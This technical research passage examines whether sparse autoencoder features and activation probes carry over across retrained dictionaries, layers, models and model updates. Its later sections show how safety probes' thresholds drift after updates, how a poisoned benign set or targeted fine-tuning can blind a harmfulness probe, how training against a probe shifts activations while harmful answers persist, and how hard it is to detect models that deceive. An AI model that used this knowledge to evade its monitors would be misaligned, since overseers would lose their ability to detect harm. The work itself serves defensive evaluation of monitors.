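Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that most features did not reappear when a sparse autoencoder was retrained on the same data. They matched the features of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of features were shared between two Pythia-160M dictionaries of about 32,000 features, and 30% between two Llama 3 8B dictionaries of 131,000. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the others.

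Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.10. Someone who searched only the second dictionary might conclude that the model has no feature for these citations.

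The share of features that overlap also depends on how the autoencoder is trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more active features per token, and more overlap with longer training. Autoencoders that penalise total activity overlapped more than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active. But Gerasimov and colleagues later found that the older type explained less of the variance in the activations at similar sparsity.

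Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. They compared only decoder directions, which is a more lenient test than Paulo and Belrose's. The average feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much text (10 billion tokens) only reduced this unstable group to about 8%.

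The unstable features mattered less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words. Removing them did less damage to the reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. Their instability is therefore less of a concern for someone who wants a general picture of the model than for someone building a detector, because the behaviour to be caught may be rare too. Suvorikova and colleagues similarly found that the weakest features, with 10% of the total squared activity, accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch between dictionaries.

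The amount of text used to train the autoencoder also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. The table shows results for a TopK variant.

| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder pairings agree on the partner | Partner also has both cosines above 0.7 |
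|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The middle column shows only that one partner was the best available by both measures, and that partner can still be a poor match. In one pair on which both pairings agreed, the 5-million-token feature responded to words about cancer and other medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

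Some of the agreement may also come from shared initial weights. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs, and in two of them the features have the same position number in both dictionaries. One of these pairs has an average cosine below 0.2. With at least 16,000 positions, the matching numbers would be very unlikely unless the two runs began from the same random weights.

After 25 to 50 million tokens, the smaller runs often reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. So two dictionaries can do equally well on overall measures and still contain different features.

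### Does removing the match do the same thing?

In November 2026, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applied the effect test to the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from one dictionary, separately removed its partner from a dictionary trained with another random seed, and compared the two changes in the output on the same held-out images. If δ is the change from removing the original feature and δ′ the change from removing its partner, the error is

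Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25. A partner with no effect would have an error of 1, and one with the right effect at half strength would just pass. In the table, a match is strong if the encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7.

| Model and layer | Features in dictionary | All matches that pass | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) |
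| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,038 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,035 of 1,301 (80%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

The top two rows give the fairest comparison of layers because the model and dictionary size are the same. (Li used the second row's setting to develop the test, and that row's count of strong matches was calculated from the number of weak ones.) Matches are more common and more reliable near the output. Depth may not be the only cause, because the layer 6 dictionaries also had more active features, with 552 on an average token compared with 76 for the half-size dictionaries at layer 11.

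Across the four settings, only 3 of more than 5,000 matches with a low cosine passed. Matches with a high decoder cosine could also fail. As a check, Li copied each dictionary but moved the encoder directions to different features. Every matched pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the partners among trained features, either.

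The usual threshold of 0.7 is too low for this purpose, as a short calculation shows. Let c be the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ the firing similarity, and r the strength of the partner relative to the original. At the layer where the features are removed, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Even if the features fire on the same tokens in the same proportions (ρ = 1) and r takes its best value, the error is 1 − c², where c is the cosine. A cosine of 0.7 therefore gives an error of 0.51, about twice the limit of 0.25, and getting below the limit requires a cosine of at least 0.87. Li used this formula to predict which pairs would pass, and it was wrong for only 23–34 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the three main settings. Most failures could thus be seen at the layer itself, before later layers had any effect. One exception had an error of 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, and the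 disagreement persisted on new images.

Two matches that each pass can still fail when chained. A match passes if the partner's effect misses the original effect by no more than half the original's length. The partner's effect may then be 1.5 times as long as the original, and the next link can miss by half of that. In the worst case the two misses add up to 1.25 times the length of the original effect, which is more than the miss from a feature with no effect at all. To guarantee a pass over two links, each link could miss by at most about 22% of the length of the effect it is matching, which is a squared error of about 0.05.

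The measured passes were concentrated in certain features, though. In the half-size dictionaries, 368 of 640 features (58%) passed into all four of the other dictionaries, compared with about 24% if passes had been independent. A core of features seems to reappear with the same effect in almost every dictionary, and a chain through that core would probably work. Li compared each pair directly and did not test chains.

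### The chain from dog to cat

Features often fail to match because dictionaries divide up the same information differently. In splitting, one broad feature corresponds to several narrow ones in another dictionary. In absorption, a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific feature already covers. Paulo and Belrose mention a feature for words starting with L that doesn't fire on "lion" because the dictionary also has a feature for that word.

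Suvorikova and colleagues give a simple model of splitting. If a narrow feature accounts for a share s of a broad feature's squared activity, and the two have equal strength wherever both fire, their firing similarity is √s. By the same formula, similarity can stay high despite absorption. A general feature that has lost 10% of its squared activity to a specific one still has a similarity of √0.9, or about 0.95, with the original, even though it no longer fires on the text that the specific feature has taken over.

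Feature splitting, where one dictionary has several features for what another covers with one, breaks chains of matches. Suppose the dictionaries of models A and C have separate features for dogs and cats, while B's has a single feature for animals. Out of 1,000 texts, 49 are about dogs, 51 about cats and 900 about neither. Every feature has a strength of 1 when it fires.

| Pair of features | Firing similarity |
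|---|---|
| "dog" in A and "animal" in B | 0.70 |
| "animal" in B and "dog" in C | 0.70 |
| "animal" in B and "cat" in C | 0.71 |
| "dog" in A and "cat" in C | 0 |
| "dog" in A and "dog" in C | 1 |

Following the closest match at each step leads from "dog" to "animal" to "cat". Both links reach 0.7, but the features at the two ends never fire together. Comparing A directly with C would have found the perfect match. Testing the intermediate feature wouldn't reveal the problem, because "animal" detects dogs with an AUROC of 0.97, which is high because most of the texts aren't about animals. The "cat" feature detects dogs with an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

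Both "dog" and "cat" in A match "animal" in B, so once you reach "animal" you can't tell which of the two you started from. Requiring every feature to have its own partner doesn't solve this, because "animal" is then matched to only one of them and the other is matched to a less related feature.

Suvorikova and colleagues replace yes-or-no matches with fractions by dividing each feature's squared activity among its counterparts. In two dictionaries for a very small story-writing model, they found a pair of features whose top words included "mom" and "dad". The method assigned 98.75% of the first feature's activity to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's total. A single similarity score would not show this difference between the two directions.

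Fractions describe a single link better, but multiplying them along a chain can still give the wrong result. In the example, all of "dog" in A goes to "animal", which then splits into 49% "dog" and 51% "cat" in C. Multiplying gives a 49% match between "dog" in A and "dog" in C, but the true figure is 100%.

Matches between groups of features can be chained even where matches between single features can't. The pair "dog" and "cat" in dictionary A matches "animal" in B, which matches "dog" and "cat" in C. Each match is correct, but the result can detect only animals, not dogs in particular. The groups must also have the same boundaries in every dictionary. If B divides animals into pets and farm animals, while C divides them into mammals and birds, each feature in B overlaps with both features in C, so the smallest group that matches is all animals. Longer chains give more chances for groups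 to merge like this.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide the best evidence for stable groups of features. The unstable features in their experiments rarely reappeared individually, but the directions from one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another. They reproduced this in artificial data by placing 20 true features in a single plane. Different runs recovered the plane but produced different directions within it, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane. A shared subspace could be safer to carry along a chain than any of the features inside it.

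Li's experiments suggest a limit to this. Li replaced a feature with up to eight features of the other dictionary, and then with a weighted sum of all of them. In the half-size dictionaries, these raised the number of passing cases from 1,790 to only 1,795 and 1,852, respectively. The weighted sums rescued at most 11 weak matches in any of the three main settings. These combinations may have helped so little because a subspace determines which directions are available, but not when the features fire.

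A chain may avoid this loss by carrying the full "dog" directions through B's activations instead of matching them to an entry in B's dictionary.

### Chained matches between layers

The most direct test of chained feature matches uses layers of one model instead of separate models. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) used published sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They paired the features of neighbouring layers one to one by comparing the autoencoders' weights, then chained these pairings to reach more distant layers. For chains starting at layers 10, 12 and 20, they compared the results with direct pairings between the first and last layers. A language model judged whether the descriptions of the paired features meant the same thing.

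The chained matches were adequate for nearby layers, especially later in the model, but diverged from the direct matches for layers farther apart. Features stayed recognisably similar for about five layers. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no one-to-one match.

This setting favoured chains because neighbouring layers read from and write to the same residual stream, which gives their features shared coordinates without any map. Paulo and Belrose add that all of these dictionaries started from the same random seed, according to the Google DeepMind team that trained them, so some of the matches may reflect the shared seed. The test also relied on descriptions, and below layer 10 almost no pairs had the same description, even between neighbouring layers.

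*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) matches features directly, even between the first and last layers. It tests matches by substituting one feature for the other and measuring how well the model still predicts text. It doesn't compare direct matches with chained ones. Nobody appears to have run Balagansky and colleagues' comparison on the dictionaries of three separately trained language models.

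### Carrying a whole dictionary to a larger model

Researchers usually start matching features between models by comparing when they fire. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) pairs features whose activity correlates on the same texts, and finds that the decoder directions of those pairs are arranged similarly in both models. This is evidence about the arrangement of many features together, so an individual pair can still be wrong.

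Chen and colleagues avoid matching features by mapping a whole autoencoder from a small model to a larger one of the same family. Each feature keeps its index, so its counterpart is obvious. However, the carried dictionary doesn't fit the larger model very well, and it left 21–42% of the variance unexplained when mapped from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. This is partly because the map can reach only as many dimensions of the larger model as the smaller model has, so the dictionary can't represent anything outside that subspace.

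A carried dictionary is a good starting point for training a new one. For Pythia-160m, training from the carried dictionary reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from random weights, even counting the computation used to fit the map. The carried features also moved less during training than features that started at random. Anyone who reuses the old labels still needs to check them, because a feature can keep its number while its direction changes.

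Chen and colleagues also asked which features transfer best. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, so "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about fostering cats, dogs and fish. They called a feature structural if it fired on all versions of a sentence, and semantic if it fired on only some. To score each transfer, they estimated how much the feature contributed to each next-word prediction in both models and correlated the two sets of estimates. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. Most features that people want as detectors are semantic, so the average score for a dictionary gives little guidance about how well any one of them transfers.

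A carried feature can also keep its old effect and gain a new one. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found a feature that turned down a particular attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature still turned down a head, but it also increased another effect of this kind, and they couldn't explain the increase. The feature would have passed a test that checked only for the original effect.

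### One dictionary for four models

Another way to avoid matching is to train one dictionary for several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is meant to be the same feature in all four. During training, the models' responses to the same text jointly determine which features are active. Half of the time, one randomly chosen model determines them alone, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running. The training also rewards reconstructing each model's activations from another model's feature strengths.

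The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries. When the 128 strongest features were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were the same in all four. The strengths of a typical feature correlated at 0.785 between models, 1.8 times the correlation for separate dictionaries matched afterwards. Training directly encourages some of this agreement, so it is less surprising than agreement between independent dictionaries would be.

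Descriptions and effects are a better test because the training doesn't reward them directly. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each description fitted the feature in each model, then correlated the scores between models.

| What the score measures | Correlation between models |
|---|---|
| How well the description fits what the feature responds to (three measures) | 0.89–0.93 |
| Whether changing the feature has the described effect | 0.37–0.46 |
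| The feature's effect on the output, by a separate measure | 0.48 |

A feature with a good description in one model usually has one in the others, but its effects carry over only partly. However, only 17–30% of features, depending on how Ognev and colleagues wrote the labels, had a label clear enough in at least one model to be used in their main transfer test.

Steering results were similarly mixed. Steering with one shared feature moved all four models towards the same concept at matched strengths, but features that only detect a particular token never worked for steering. Stronger steering produces more of the concept but makes the text less fluent. This trade-off was similar but not identical in the four models, so the strength still needs to be set for each one.

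Shared numbering doesn't prevent one concept from splitting into several features either. Ognev and colleagues found two separate features for the word "United". With shared numbering, any chain of matches between the four models ends at the feature it started from. As with shared spaces for whole activations, that consistency doesn't show that the feature has the same effect in the first and last models.

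*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) first maps four models into a shared space and then trains one autoencoder there. For every pair of models, about 24 of the 32 strongest features on the same input were the same (an overlap of about 0.6, calculated as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one). If two models had each been compared only with a third, overlaps of this size would guarantee only 16 shared features between them, fewer than the direct comparisons found. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, a fifth model added after the autoencoder was trained.

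Ognev and colleagues also added new models to a finished dictionary, which lets us compare reusing another model's encoder with training a new one. They left Gemma out of the original training and later connected it to one of the other models with a linear map. The dictionary then explained 69% as much variance as Gemma's own dictionary would. Training a new encoder and decoder for Gemma, while keeping the shared features fixed, raised this to 98%. The correlation of feature strengths with the other models rose much less, from 0.72 to 0.785. A reused encoder may therefore be good enough to detect when a feature is active but still lose much of what the feature is supposed to represent.

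## What a direct check on the target model must measure

The last of the five premises behind a chain of matches is that the probe's threshold still fits the target model. AUROC can't test this, because a map or a model update can shift all the scores without changing their order.

### Same ranking, many more false alarms

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the extent of this after model updates. They trained probes for harmful prompts on one version of a model and set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of benign prompts. They then ran the same prompts through a newer version, with the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates of public models, two of them on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 cases.

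The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The table shows five of the cases.

| Update | False-alarm rate, new divided by old | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
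| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is higher because it averages over many random splits of the benign prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers would have seen about 25 false alarms for each real one before the update and about 190 after it. The failure in the last row is more dangerous because alarms become rarer and the probe misses far more harmful prompts.

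Eight of the ten increases occurred in the nine cases where Shire and Kim gave both versions raw text. All nine of those updates started from a base model, one not yet trained to chat. In the other nine cases, at least the newer version received chat formatting, and all but one of the updates started from a chat model. Either the format or the kind of update may therefore explain the difference.

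The updated models had not lost the information. When Shire and Kim refitted the probes on the new versions, AUROC typically changed by less than 0.01. Most of the drift came from two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. If these go from μ₀ and σ₀ to μ₁ and σ₁, a score x moves to roughly

x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀

Counting the moved scores that pass the old threshold gave the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 combinations of update and layer, and in 77% of the 22 where the rate had really changed. Using only the change in the mean lowered these figures to 73% and 41%. This method needs scores from the updated model, so it can't forecast the drift, only explain it afterwards.

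Small changes in benign scores matter because a threshold that only 1% of benign prompts exceed lies far out in the tail. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean. If the mean rises by half a standard deviation, 3.4% of benign prompts exceed the same threshold. If the standard deviation also grows by 30%, 8% exceed it.

Neither the overall similarity of the two models' activations nor the probe's own confidence is a reliable warning sign. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity index stayed above 0.99 (out of 1) at every layer tested, yet false alarms tripled. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added artificial noise to activations until a toxicity probe's AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, but its average confidence fell by only 14%. They describe this noise as a drift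 of about 1°, but their formula adds it separately to each of some 900 entries, which makes the drift about 31°. The experiment is therefore better evidence that confidence is unreliable than that a small drift breaks a probe.

### Repairing the threshold

Resetting the threshold was the simplest repair and worked best. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and moved the threshold to the score that 1% of them exceeded. In the nine raw-text cases, this brought the false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target on average. The repair needs no new labels, but it doesn't restore lost detection. In the first Mistral case, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

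A fitted map does not replace this step. Shire and Kim also mapped the new model's activations back to the old model's and kept the old probe and threshold, as the probe rule does. The false-alarm rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge maps, and in 13 of the 27 with rotations.

This qualifies an earlier, more optimistic result. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested unchanged probes after two kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1–3% of cases, but fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. Realigning the activations with unlabelled text then repaired all 111 damaged cases selected for that test. A case counted as repaired if the probe recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70, which can happen even when its threshold is badly wrong. A modest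 fall in AUROC can also accompany a larger fall in detection at a low false-alarm rate. For Duan's harmfulness probes, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

The benign prompts must come from a stored set that can be trusted. Shire and Kim tried using live traffic instead, setting the new threshold so that the same share of all prompts raised an alarm before and after the update. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the threshold rose too, and the probe caught only 21–32% of harmful prompts. But an attacker who slipped ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a stored set of 1,000 could raise the new threshold so far that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

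### Model versions as a chain

Successive versions of a model form a chain even if nobody sets out to build one. Someone trains a probe on version 1 and keeps using it on versions 2, 3 and 4. Because they don't fit a map between versions, they are in effect assuming at each link that the activations haven't changed.

Suppose each update raises the benign scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, and scores follow a normal distribution.

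| Updates since the threshold was set | False-alarm rate | Increase over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 3.4% | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 5.8% | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 9.2% | 1.6 times |

A check that compares each version with the previous one and flags a change only when the rate doubles would flag nothing here, even though the rate has risen ninefold. The check should therefore compare every version with the original target.

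Real model updates can shift a probe's false-alarm rate in different directions. Five of Shire and Kim's updates are successive training stages of two models, OLMo-2 and Tulu-3. The first stage for OLMo-2, from base model to chat model, multiplied false alarms by 5.9, though the text format changed at the same time. The four later stages multiplied them by between 0.78 and 1.06. Shire and Kim trained a new probe and set a new threshold for every stage, so they didn't measure how drift accumulates across stages, but these figures suggest that one large early jump can matter more than several small steps. Drift didn't increase with the amount of training either. When they fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25, 100 and 400 steps, the false-alarm rate was furthest off after 25 steps.

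In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) applied the same probe to successive checkpoints of a model learning to code by reinforcement learning. The probe read which of several items in a prompt belonged to a given name. Its accuracy fell at every checkpoint they sampled, from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so about half of the loss came from keeping the old probe, and a new threshold can't repair this kind of loss.

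### Which benign texts to use

The texts used to set a threshold can matter more than whether the probe is carried or native. Alpman and Altun chose a threshold that flagged 5% of benign prompts from a prompt-injection dataset, then applied it to the safe prompts in XSTest, many of which contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. The carried mean-difference probe flagged 31% of the safe XSTest prompts and the native one flagged 27%, so most of the error came from the choice of texts.

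They then split XSTest's 250 safe prompts at random into halves of 125, set the threshold on one half and measured false alarms on the other. Over 100 such splits, the typical false-alarm rate was 5.0%. At that threshold, the carried probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts and the native probe 86%. A carried logistic probe also kept its false alarms near 5% but caught only 51% of unsafe prompts.

The 5% figure is no evidence that the probe works. The two halves are interchangeable, so even a random score would flag about the same share of each. A detector based on similarities to anchor texts also stayed near 5%, yet it caught only 18% of unsafe prompts. Benign texts are therefore enough to set the threshold, but measuring what the probe catches at that threshold requires harmful examples.

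A rate measured on 125 prompts is also imprecise. At a true rate of 5%, one expects about six alarms, and the standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 125) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. The measured rate will usually fall somewhere between 1% and 9%. The threshold itself comes from another 125 prompts and adds an error of the same size, which raises the total to √2 × 1.9, or about 2.8 points. One split in twenty should then give a rate above roughly 9.5%, and Alpman and Altun found 10.2%. Measuring a 5% rate to within one point takes about 1,800 benign prompts. For a 1% target, 125 prompts are hopeless, since they would produce only one alarm on average.

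The test texts should resemble real use in other ways too. When trained on short prompts, carried probes scored an AUROC of only 0.72–0.76 on documents of about 4,000 tokens with hidden instructions, and native probes scored just 0.77. In another test, an attacker could try 20 endings for each attack. The carried probe still had an AUROC of 0.95, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught half of the attacks, while the native probe caught 83%.

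### Testing takes more labels than training

Depending on the task, a native probe needs between about 4 and 57 labelled examples to equal a carried one. These counts are rough; a second run by Alpman and Altun gave 13 instead of 21 for true statements. Averaging probes from several source models raises the number needed to 6 on XSTest, 27 for true statements, and more than 64 for harmful requests and for hard mathematics problems. Combining the carried direction with a few target labels clearly beat using either alone on only one of four tasks.

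Checking the carried probe takes many more labels than that. Suppose its true AUROC is 0.80 and it is tested on 10 positive and 10 negative examples. The standard error is about 0.10, so the test could barely separate a good probe from a mediocre one. Reducing the error to 0.03 takes about 110 examples of each kind. With that many labelled examples from the target, some could be used to train a native probe, which would usually be at least as good as the carried one.

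Carried probes therefore have a fairly narrow role. They make sense as a stopgap in the first days after a model change, before anyone has collected labels. They also make sense when someone else, such as an outside auditor, holds the labelled examples and will report test results but not share the texts.

Setting the threshold requires running hundreds of benign texts through the target model. The same texts can serve as anchors for a direct map unless the source model is gone and nobody saved its activations on them. This further narrows the case for a chain. A chain doesn't make setting the threshold more work, because it is set only once, on the final model, however many maps the probe has passed through.

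### What to measure for each tool

Features need to be measured again even when they are carried between versions of the same model. Tsatsos describes work by Galichin and colleagues in which feature dictionaries trained on base models reconstructed chat models' activations 7–8% worse, and the features fired in different patterns. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* quotes a report in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training.

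| Tool | What a chain can supply | What to measure on the target | A result that shows why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for a property of the text | A direction that usually ranks texts nearly as well as one from a direct map | AUROC on labelled texts; false alarms on benign texts from real use; share of harmful texts caught at that threshold | The worst chain for harmful requests kept 47% of the direct map's above-chance AUROC (Alpman and Altun); a fixed threshold went from 1% to 15% false alarms (Shire and Kim) |
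| Probe for the model's behaviour | A guess at which prompts tempt models in general | The target's own behaviour on the test prompts, then everything in the row above | Carried logistic probes for giving in to the user kept 39% of the native probes' above-chance AUROC (Alpman and Altun) |
| Steering vector | A direction to try | Change in behaviour and side effects at several strengths, compared with a vector made from shuffled labels | For truthfulness from Llama to Gemma, the probe kept 89% and the vector 44%, over a single hop (Sadeghi and Becker) |
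| Autoencoder feature | A candidate match, or a carried direction with its old description | Which texts activate it, and how the output changes when it is removed | Only 12–70% of matched features had nearly the same effect, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size (Li) |

### When the bad behaviour is rare or hidden

These checks assume that someone can find examples of the behaviour in the target model, which may be impossible for the behaviours that worry people most. If a model deceives its users in one conversation out of 10,000, collecting 20 examples means checking about 200,000 conversations. If it deceives them well, the people checking will also label some of the lies as honest. One could argue that these are the cases where a carried probe is needed, and that requiring direct validation means giving up on detection.

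The objection is correct that full validation is sometimes infeasible. That doesn't make an untested chain more reliable, and several partial checks are still possible.

It is always possible to calibrate a probe on benign conversations, because they are plentiful. This shows how many false alarms to expect, and so whether people can review them all, but it can't show whether the probe detects anything. Shire and Kim demonstrated this by fine-tuning a model to make the probe miss one category of harmful prompts. For one of the three categories they tried, the attack succeeded in three runs out of five. In those runs, the probe caught at least 10 percentage points fewer prompts in that category, but the drop wasn't visible in overall AUROC or the benign scores. A small secret set of 47–99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed every successful attack. Such a set protects only the categories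 it contains, and Shire and Kim didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it.

Induced cases are the best substitute for natural ones. Researchers can instruct the target to lie, or train a copy of it to lie. If the probe misses even these lies, there is little reason to trust it on subtler ones. A success is less informative than a failure. If the probe catches all of 60 induced lies, researchers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of lies of that kind, but it may still miss lies the model tells for its own reasons. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors that did well on instructed lies were often close to guessing on models trained to lie. Training a copy also changes its activations, so the probe may behave differently on the copy and on the original.

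The target's training history also matters. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* used a fixed probe as a training signal. The models learned to shift their activations across the probe's boundary while their answers stayed largely harmful. A new probe could still have detected the harmfulness, but the old one could not. If developers have trained a target against a probe, carrying a similar probe over to it is especially risky, and a test on benign text won't reveal the problem.

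Reviewers can also read the conversations that the probe flags. This shows what share of the alarms are real but not how many cases the probe misses. Reading unflagged conversations helps little when the behaviour is rare. If reviewers find no cases in 3,000 of them, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below one in 1,000, which is ten times the rate in the example.

The last partial check needs no labels. One can carry the same probe to the target by several routes, such as a direct map and chains through two different intermediates, and compare the resulting scores. If two sets of scores have a correlation of ρ, at least one of them has a correlation of at most √((1 + ρ)/2) with the true property. At ρ = 0.2, that limit is 0.77. Disagreement proves that at least one route is inaccurate, but not which one.

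Agreement between the routes proves much less, because they all start from one probe and so share its mistakes. If that probe learned to recognise instructions to lie, the scores can agree perfectly even when every route misses lies the target tells without being told to. Agreement is more meaningful when the routes start from probes trained on different kinds of deception, since those probes are less likely to have learned the same shortcut.
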